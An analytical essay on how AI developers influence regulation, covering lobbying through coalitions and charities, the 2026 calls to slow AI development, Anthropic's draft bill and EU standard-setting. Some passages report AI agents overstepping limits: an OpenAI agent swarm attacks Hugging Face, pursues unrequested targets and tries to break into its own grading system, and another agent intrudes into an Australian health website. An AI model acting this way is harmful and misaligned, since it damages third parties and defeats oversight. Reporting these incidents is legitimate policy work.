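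Tran and colleagues also found that trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did, and government documents 2.3 times as often. They suggest a division of labour in which firms rely on informal sources and their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own organisation's work. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies, so any danger of a few voices supplying regulators with their own evidence isn't confined to companies.

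None of this shows what the regulators did with the comments, and many of the proceedings have not led to a regulation. Even a comment that an agency mentions by name may have had no effect. In a study that Tran and colleagues cite, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies also invite comments only after deciding that a subject deserves attention, so comments are better evidence of developers' influence on the remedy than on which problems agencies take up.

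### Risks that developers seldom write about

A risk can stay off the agenda because the people with the most expertise ignore it. To look for such gaps, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, ran keyword searches on developers' technical reports and similar papers from 2022 to 2025 for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Discrimination, harmful content, factual errors and malicious use came up regularly, and weapons and cyberattacks came up more often in the last two years. The documents hardly mentioned deskilling, in which people lose abilities that they hand over to AI, or addiction to chatbots.

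Academic research had the same gap. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for keywords, and found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the 10 were about addiction and none were about deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but it would have to miss a great many for these threats to be more than a small share of the research.

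Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why some AI risks get more attention than others, which they describe as largely their own perception. Developers earn users' trust by reducing errors, but they have no obvious commercial reason to encourage people to use a chatbot less. Gradual loss of skill is harder to detect than an offensive sentence. Academics often follow the industry's research because the industry has the money and computers. Developers also concentrate on risks that the law already covers, so in this case lawmakers set the developers' agenda.

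Lawmakers can still take up a risk that developers neglect. In 2025, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Bereaved parents and journalists had made that problem hard to ignore without help from a technical report. Deskilling has no comparable victims who could testify to a committee, so the lack of expert attention may matter more for that risk.

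### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

The clearest recent attempt by a developer to set the agenda began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026; reported the same day in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet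 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether the developer keeps its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though not a halt, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he added that because laws take time, companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime.

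The essay follows Kingdon's pattern closely. Amodei named a problem, explained why safety research was falling behind and offered a remedy that his company could start using immediately. Part of that remedy predated the July incident. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he had published by June, Amodei had already complained that political institutions move too slowly for AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the earlier essay also called for government authority to intervene when a developer deploys a dangerous system. According to the same article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the September proposal and promised to admit outside evaluators too.

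On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned from voluntary measures to principles for a law. According to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, developers under such a law would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, submit to independent tests and host outside evaluators, and government could block unsafe models. Under the same proposals, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

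Other developers spoke up at the same time. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) covers an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. An Axios article republished by Ya Libnan quotes Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, as saying there was no way forward without regulation. It also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Hassabis was supporting a politician's proposal, so his statement is weak evidence that developers led politicians.

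The following dates show how much had changed in law by then.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | None |
| September | Two members of Congress introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI | A bill that has not passed |
| 29 September | Leading developers sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |
| 12 October | An Australian parliamentary committee sends its early advice | Advice only |
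| 10 November | Australia's government announces mandatory rules | A plan without a draft bill |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's proposal | None |

In the United States, the calls produced much discussion but no binding rule. The Axios article reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks between the essays. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American legislation as largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

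The best evidence that Amodei influenced the agenda is the spread of the idea of embedded evaluators. Within three weeks of his first essay, OpenAI had adopted it and, by Amodei's account, the White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Government officials had taken up a developer's remedy, but without making it binding. His proposal to limit the pace of progress, which would burden developers far more, had not had a comparable influence on American policy.

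Observers disagree about whether Anthropic wants binding limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, liked the second essay but objected that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was a much weaker industry draft. His objection carries weight if Hall and Deardorff are right, because experts and draft text help an understaffed legislator more than an essay does, and where a company directs that help shows its priorities.

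Congress may still act in 2027. Stanton reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders have joined the calls for a bill. If a bill passes, the change of majority will be at least as plausible a cause as Amodei's writing.

### Safety work as a substitute for oversight

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make the more serious accusation that companies use protective technologies to escape or redirect regulation. For example, a company might train a model on synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones, to try to keep its work outside privacy law. Yew and Judge also warn that safety evaluations, audits and the open release of models can lead regulators to focus on voluntary standards that the industry controls, when they might otherwise have set up independent oversight.

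OpenAI's November proposal fits this description well. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, developers would agree among themselves on limits to how far AI can surpass people, with no specific role for governments. The proposal does not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

OpenAI also suggested the measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them on its private code, so a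 regulator who adopted this threshold would have to rely on OpenAI to know whether the company had crossed it.

Amodei's second essay is harder to reconcile with Yew and Judge's argument. He would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block the training or release of a model. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A company trying to avoid oversight would gain little from such a law, but it could gain from asking for one that it didn't expect to pass.

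Independent oversight can also be weaker than it sounds. Thezvi reports that developers have admitted outside evaluators but have not given them all the access that "employee-like" implied, partly to protect intellectual property. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, in an essay that Common Dreams cites, argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine the danger a future model will pose. Official approval could therefore reassure the public without changing what companies do.

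Yew and Judge's argument depends on what would have happened without the voluntary work. If Congress was ready to create a regulator but settled for company evaluations, the evaluations displaced oversight. But with a president opposed to regulation in 2026, there may have been little oversight to displace. Lyon's work on environmental agreements raises the same difficulty.

### Incidents as a cause of new rules

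Lawmakers may also have been responding to the behaviour of AI systems, regardless of what chief executives wrote about it. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for writing his essay. If the same attack alarmed legislators, the essay may not have influenced a bill that followed it.

The American bill supports this explanation. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, after several developers' models had broken through their safeguards. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, so Sanders and Casar are very unlikely to have taken their remedy from him.

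Australia provides a better test, because its government has promised binding rules. An OpenAI agent got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, describes the government's response. A review across several agencies, led by the prime minister's department, made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider mandatory deadlines for reporting misbehaving AI. The government released the recommendations on 10 November and accepted them. The same day, it announced that it would legislate rules for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them.

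Companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changes to the rules. Each duty reflects a recommendation in the parliamentary committee's letter of 12 October. The government called the intrusion unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate. Officials therefore had good reason to investigate the problem themselves, which gave OpenAI less control over how they understood it.

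The incident is the most convincing explanation for the timing. Amodei's second essay came too late to have had any effect. His first came a month before the committee's letter, but the announced duties include no limit on the pace of development. Some of the duties, particularly outside evaluation and published safety frameworks, resemble what developers already did or had offered to do. Developers' earlier work may therefore have shaped part of the response, even if an accident prompted it. Researchers and other governments had promoted similar measures, so confirming this would require knowing which submissions the committee relied on.

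In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) finds a similar sequence in the history of technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT. People marvel at an invention, then fear it and then demand laws, which large companies help shape. Dickinson opposes most technology-specific legislation, and his examples support that view. But fear does not always lead to law, as the attack on Hugging Face also alarmed Americans, yet Congress had passed no law in response by the end of November. Kingdon's political stream helps explain the difference, because Australia had a government willing to legislate.

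Developers may have more influence over what happens next. Piper Alderman notes that Australia has yet to decide which companies the rules will cover, what counts as an incident, how evaluators will get access without exposing trade secrets, and how large the penalties will be. Companies can give a busy department a great deal of help with these technical questions.

One provision would restrict how authorities can use information that a company volunteers about an incident. The committee recommended broader protection of this kind and the government has agreed to explore it, but the November announcement did not include it. Companies have an interest in such protection, and regulators may want it too, because a company that fears punishment has less reason to report a near miss.

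## Lobbying through coalitions, trade associations and funded allies

When an AI developer asks a government to protect the incident reports it submits voluntarily, officials can easily see its interest and allow for it. They are less likely to be wary when a charity or a group of hospitals makes the same request. Companies in many industries therefore lobby partly through trade associations they pay dues to, coalitions they help assemble, and non-profit organisations they fund.

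### Why a company speaks through others

One reason companies lobby through allies is credibility. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging whether a coalition seems credible instead of examining its claims. If so, a company with a poor reputation gains more from a trusted partner than from a better argument. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Monsanto executive who wrote, in an email about outside advocates for the company's weedkiller, that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

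A coalition can also make support look broad. *About Coalition Lobbying*, a page by SMACNA, a trade association of American sheet metal and air conditioning contractors, explains that coalitions tell officials that a whole industry is united. That is useful to a legislator who has to guess whether a bill can pass, whatever she thinks of the industry.

Finally, an intermediary gives a company distance from unpopular positions. A developer can call for AI regulation in speeches while its trade association opposes each bill that would introduce it. If questioned, the developer can reply that the association speaks for hundreds of members. Sometimes that is a fair answer, because a member can be outvoted. Outsiders rarely see the internal debate, so they can't tell whether the developer was outvoted or is glad to let the association take the blame.

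### Charities that comment after a donation

Large American companies often give to charities through foundations, which must list their grants on tax forms. Bertrand and colleagues matched these forms with the comments that organisations send to federal agencies about proposed rules. Their data for 2003–2016 include 16,008 comments from 892 companies and 52,488 comments from 11,002 recipients of corporate grants.

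A bank and a housing charity might comment on the same rules every year whether or not the bank gives the charity money, so Bertrand and colleagues compared the same company and charity at times with and without a recent donation. They also measured how similar two comments were by turning each into a list of numbers reflecting the words it used, with extra weight for words that are rare elsewhere, and taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

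| What tends to follow a donation | Size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The charity comments on the same rule as the company | 76% more likely | The two may have come to share an interest that year |
| Their comments resemble each other | 0.061 standard deviations above the pair's usual level | Significant only at the 10% level |
| The agency's discussion of the final rule resembles the company's comment | 0.16 standard deviations more than for other companies | The discussion is not the binding text |
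| The agency cites the company by name | 33% more often | Covers only agencies that regularly name commenters |

The first effect is large and the second is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.061 standard deviations would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and the third result would move a typical company's comment to about the 56th.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for why charities' comments resemble those of their corporate donors. Charities may sell their opinions, or a company may look for charities that already agree with it and pay for the staff time they need to write a comment. The timing gives some support to the first explanation, since donations made after a comment did not predict a closer resemblance. But a company could also have donated at a moment when a charity happened to agree with it. Similar words could also carry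 opposite messages, so Bertrand and colleagues checked whether the comments differed more in tone after a donation. They did not, but they did not become more alike in tone either, which counts slightly against the idea that the money buys agreement.

Some of their cases look much more like bought support. They cite a New York Times account of the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, which had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, as the utility pressed the state to weaken its energy efficiency goals, the conference filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material. The state commission cited the comments in its ruling and cut the goals by 90%.

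Which of the two readings is right matters less to a regulator, who can be misled either way. A charity that sincerely agrees with its donor still misleads an agency that treats its comment as independent evidence, unaware that the donor paid for it. Most other charities may disagree but lack the money to write. Disclosing the funding would help, because the agency could then give the comment less weight.

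The sums needn't be large by corporate standards. The average company's foundation gave $9 million a year, including about $700,000 to charities that commented on the same rules as the company. In an earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would equal about 35% of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

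AI developers have good reason to use this method, since the effects in *Hall of Mirrors* tended to be stronger in industries that a few companies dominate. But the study doesn't show whether they do. Its data end in 2016 and exclude companies' direct gifts, which are harder to trace than foundation grants. The bodies described so far are comparatively open about their funding. The AI Safety Fund and the Partnership on AI both name their donors, so an official can look up who paid. A direct grant that neither the company nor the recipient announces would be closer to the problem Bertrand and colleagues describe.

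### Diverse support and committee agendas

Most bills in Congress die in committee without a vote. The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz studied which ones survive, in his 2017 dissertation, *Prioritized Interests*, and a 2020 journal article of the same name. He used the public positions that organisations took on bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. The dissertation's main analysis covers 4,757 bills.

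Lorenz grouped the organisations into categories by industry or cause. For each bill, he subtracted the number of categories among the opponents from the number among the supporters. If ten chipmakers and a nurses' union support a bill and two banks oppose it, the ten chipmakers count as one category, so the supporters have two categories, the opponents have one, and the net score is 1.

Bills with higher scores were more likely to get a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill, or to reach the full chamber. Moving from one standard deviation below the average score to one above it raised the probability by 9.3 percentage points (the unit is inferred from the coefficients). The same move in the number of supporting organisations, relative to opponents, lowered it by 10.8 points. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side made no reliable difference. They were measured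 in units of $2.675 million, enough for one political committee to give every member of Congress the legal maximum.

The coefficients also give an estimate of the effect of one more ally when a bill's supporters already outnumber its opponents. On net, another organisation from an industry already in support would lower the odds of committee action by about 1%, while one from a new industry or cause would raise them by about 2%. SMACNA's united industry may therefore be the wrong thing to show a committee chair, because the chair learns more from an unexpected supporter.

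*How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz's LegBranch article for a general audience, explains why. Committee time is scarce, and chairs prefer not to waste it on bills that will fail later. Support from many kinds of organisation suggests that a bill can win votes from members representing many kinds of district. The effect was stronger under divided government, when a bill needs wider support to become law. Washington will have divided government from January 2027, so AI developers who want a federal law should gain more from allies outside their industry.

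None of this proves that the coalitions caused the committees to act. Lobbyists can see which bills have a good chance, and organisations may choose to support those. Lorenz partly addressed this problem by controlling for the total number of groups lobbying on each bill, but a popular, well-drafted bill would still attract both varied supporters and a committee's attention. He takes a fairly benign view of his results, since they suggest that committees respond more to breadth of support than to money. *Hall of Mirrors* complicates that view, because a company can pay for some of that breadth.

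### Coalitions before federal agencies

Coalitions also seem to help in agency rulemaking, even though agencies don't need a legislature's votes to write rules. Bertrand and colleagues cite *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (Nelson and Yackee, 2012), a study of coalitions in federal rulemaking, as evidence that a coalition can succeed where a single organisation would not. Large organisations often recruit smaller ones. According to *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, part of a longer work on public participation in rulemaking, Nelson and Yackee were among those who documented this. It adds that a few large advocacy organisations mobilise almost all public participation, so companies are not the only ones that assemble allies.

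Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed organisations' jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that included different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

Business does better at a later stage, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules before agencies publish them. Interest groups can ask for meetings during this review. Haeder and Yackee examined more than 1,500 regulations reviewed this way and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. The public comment file is open to anyone, and an agency may have to defend its response to the comments in court. The review attracts far less attention, which may be why companies need fewer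 allies there. An AI developer could therefore appear to have little influence in the public comments and still get the changes it wants during the review.

### Trade associations and SB 1047

The first big test of these methods on frontier AI came in California in 2024, when the legislature took up SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce and the AI Alliance campaigned against it. Large technology companies belong to or fund all four groups. The opponents argued, among other things, that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models.

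The companies themselves were divided. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill in their own names. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. No association could have accurately claimed to speak for AI developers as a group, which limits the appearance of unity that SMACNA recommends.

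The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, which is close to what the associations had said. But some academics, investors and Democratic members of Congress had also pressed him to veto it, several with similar arguments. The associations may have swayed him while he was undecided, or he may have already made up his mind.

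Anthropic's influence is easier to see because the text changed after its letter. A company that requests specific amendments in its own name leaves a record that a company lobbying through an association does not, so direct lobbying may look more powerful than it is.

### An ally that left

A company that gains credibility from a partner can lose it when the partner leaves. In October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI, whose members included Google, Amazon, Meta and other large developers. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also cited its call for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which an organisation working by consensus with the companies was unlikely to adopt.

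Access Now had observed the Partnership as a member and had no product to sell, so its judgement deserves some weight. But it was only one of many members, and most of the others stayed, perhaps because they had seen changes that Access Now had missed, or because they found membership useful even without changes. The resignation did the Partnership little lasting damage, judging by how many partners it later had. In a body of that size, the companies do not depend on any single charity, so each charity has less leverage than the equal split of board seats suggests.

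### Political committees

Since 2025, people in the AI industry have also funded election campaigns through rival political committees. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife. It wants a single national approach to AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI.

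Public First Action, led by the former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026. Anthropic and another developer on the Frontier Model Forum's board have therefore ended up on opposite sides of elections about whether to make safety practices compulsory, although Anthropic gave company money and the other developer is involved through its president's personal fortune.

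Brockman gives to Leading the Future as an individual, so OpenAI can support regulation in public without answering for what the committee does. He also co-signed Altman's call for limits on AI's intelligence. His donations are compatible with that call if he wants federal limits and no state ones, but the distinction may not matter to a state legislator who faces millions of dollars of advertising against him. Anthropic gave in its own name, which makes its donation easier to trace and criticise.

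Votes are a poor guide to what this money achieves. An advertisement can attack a candidate over a subject unrelated to AI, and Leading the Future's attacks on Bores included his past work for the data company Palantir. A defeat would then be weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. The bigger effect may be on other legislators, who can see that sponsoring an AI bill might expose them to similar attacks. If some of them quietly decide against it, the money will have shaped the agenda without any vote or comment that shows its influence.

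### What OpenAI told European officials

A company can leave an unpopular position to an ally or trade association, or argue for it privately itself. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license developers of the most capable AI models. A month later TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, based on documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

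The central document was a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act. An early draft of the Act placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and some proposals would have put general-purpose models in that class. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also objected to a proposal to class systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work, and suggested that the Act's labelling rules would be enough.

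TIME found that several of the changes OpenAI wanted appeared in the version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That version did not automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk, and it gave their developers a shorter list of duties. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, and the text was a compromise among many parties. OpenAI's paper is therefore weaker evidence of the company's influence on the text than of what it wanted.

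The paper is also weaker evidence of double-dealing than the headline implies. OpenAI wrote it two months before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, and could have changed its position in that time, especially after the release. The company told TIME that officials had asked for its comments and that the Act had changed a great deal since. But when Altman asked for heavier duties in Washington, OpenAI had not told the public that it had asked for lighter ones in Europe. Senators might have asked him different questions if they had known.

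### Anthropic's draft bill

The gap is much shorter in Anthropic's case. On 16 October 2026, five weeks after Dario Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would require the largest developers to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The department could also try to block a model, but only under the narrow conditions listed in Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would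 also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a model that gave dangerous medical advice would not qualify, however many people it harmed.

Even then the department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

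Evaluators would register with the department, review developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But developers would still choose whom to hire, so a thorough evaluator that finds faults could lose future work to a quicker one that finds none. The draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

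The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, though it would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names laws in California, New York and Illinois that it would override. He finds Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both bills would override such laws, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

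Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. His conclusion depends on whether a state court would grant such an order today. He also objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. That objection may be overstated, because the department could not bring a case without showing a risk of mass injury or enormous damage, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore that risk.

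The draft's rigidity is harder to defend. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Amodei himself complains that political institutions move too slowly for AI. Hashim warns that the bill could forestall stronger regulation, much as voluntary measures do in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Because the bill would also close off the states, the next campaign would have to start in Congress, where it is hardest to win.

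On the other side, Stanciuc notes that the thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws. Hashim himself considers the provisions on company security, escaping models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. He also describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and a company in that position has an honest reason to want court review when an official could shut down its product. But that doesn't explain why evaluators should need no licence.

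In a brief public defence, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

The draft is closer to some of Anthropic's public statements than to others. Baker Botts traces it to a policy framework that the company had published in June, so its general direction was already public. The draft differs much more from Amodei's second essay, published six weeks after the leak, on both blocking powers and state laws. Critics may have changed the company's mind, in which case the leak did more for the bill than private consultation had. The essay could also have been meant for a different audience from the draft. The revised bill should show which explanation is right, because lobbyists will have to ask members of Congress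 for whatever it contains.

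## How European standards committees write the detail of the AI Act

Unlike Anthropic's bill, which members of Congress would have to introduce and pass, the technical requirements that company employees help write in Europe can take legal effect without a parliamentary vote. The AI Act describes in general terms what providers of "high-risk" AI systems must achieve. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the harmonised standards that supply the detail.

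High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Separate duties and a code of practice apply to general-purpose models such as GPT, so JTC 21's work matters to frontier developers mainly when their models are built into high-risk products.

### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not harm the child who plays with it, and engineers work out which chemicals and materials the requirement rules out. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that legislation sets the goals and harmonised standards define how to reach them.

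On 22 May 2023, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. Legislators had not yet agreed on the final text of the Act, and in 2025 the Commission replaced the request with an amended one.

Experts from the national standards bodies write the drafts in working groups. Each finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. European Commission officials follow the drafting but do not write or vote. In reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials were observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice.

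The Commission then assesses the standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, the text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests. The Commission can reject a standard that doesn't meet the Act's requirements. If the standard does meet them, the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content, even if officials would have preferred something stricter.

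A standard that passes is cited in the Official Journal, and it gives a presumption of conformity only after that. A provider may use a different method but must then show that it is good enough, which is slower and more expensive. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that harmonised standards, though voluntary in theory, are almost compulsory in practice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that they form part of EU law.

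Sometimes the standard also affects who checks a system. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own. The Act normally requires an independent assessor for certain biometric systems, such as some that recognise faces, but a provider that applies harmonised standards can choose to do without one. If those standards are weak, the provider could meet them without an independent assessor who might have noticed the weakness.

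Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the reference. Public authorities therefore control the beginning and end of the process, while private bodies control the middle. This is clearly co-regulation, and the committee's influence on the rules does not have to be inferred from similar wording. It remains unclear whose preferences the rules reflect.

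### The dispute over quality management

Article 17 of the Act is the best requirement to trace because its standard has gone from request to citation. It requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling, risk management, monitoring after the product is on the market, and reporting serious incidents. The article doesn't specify how often to test or how thorough the tests must be.

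ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work, was already a candidate for the standard. Agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international standards where these meet European requirements. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes an unnamed expert who sat on both the European and the international committee and described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001. Adopting it would have left companies that already followed it with much less to change. The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 for the international committee was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

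But ISO/IEC 42001 fitted the Act badly because it concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. Risk in the Act also means the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, while in the standard it means risk to the organisation.

Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year. Correcting the fault would cost the company €1 million, and it expects complaints and lost customers to cost it €200,000. If the company considers only the risk to itself, it has no reason to correct the fault. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts however little it costs the company.

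JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international standard line by line, keep what fitted and depart from the rest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The Commission independently judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

The outcome was a separate European standard, EN 18286:2026. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, and *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that providers who follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17.

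The large companies therefore lost the main argument, although they had an existing text, a friendly editor and a rule that favoured international standards. This is fairly strong evidence that they do not simply get what they want from JTC 21. They may still have won on many details, since the committee kept whatever it could align. The Act itself also contradicted them on the main argument, which gave Commission officials a clear reason to refuse. Officials have a much weaker basis for refusing where the Act is vague.

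The international committee also influences standards well beyond quality management. A progress chart that JTC 21 published in autumn 2024 showed that more than a third of its planned standards were highly or very highly similar to international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven editors worked for companies.

### Where the Act is vague

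Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for bias but sets no limit on how much bias a system may have. Whoever sets these limits makes a political choice as well as a technical one.

Take a hiring tool that makes more mistakes about women than about men. One possible standard would allow a difference of at most two percentage points. Another would require the provider to measure the difference, record it and consider remedies. A provider that finds a difference of 15 points fails the first standard but can pass the second, so long as its paperwork is in order. (These figures are invented too.)

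Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards committees often focus more on process than on outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could meet every requirement and still do harm. The codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had the same weakness.

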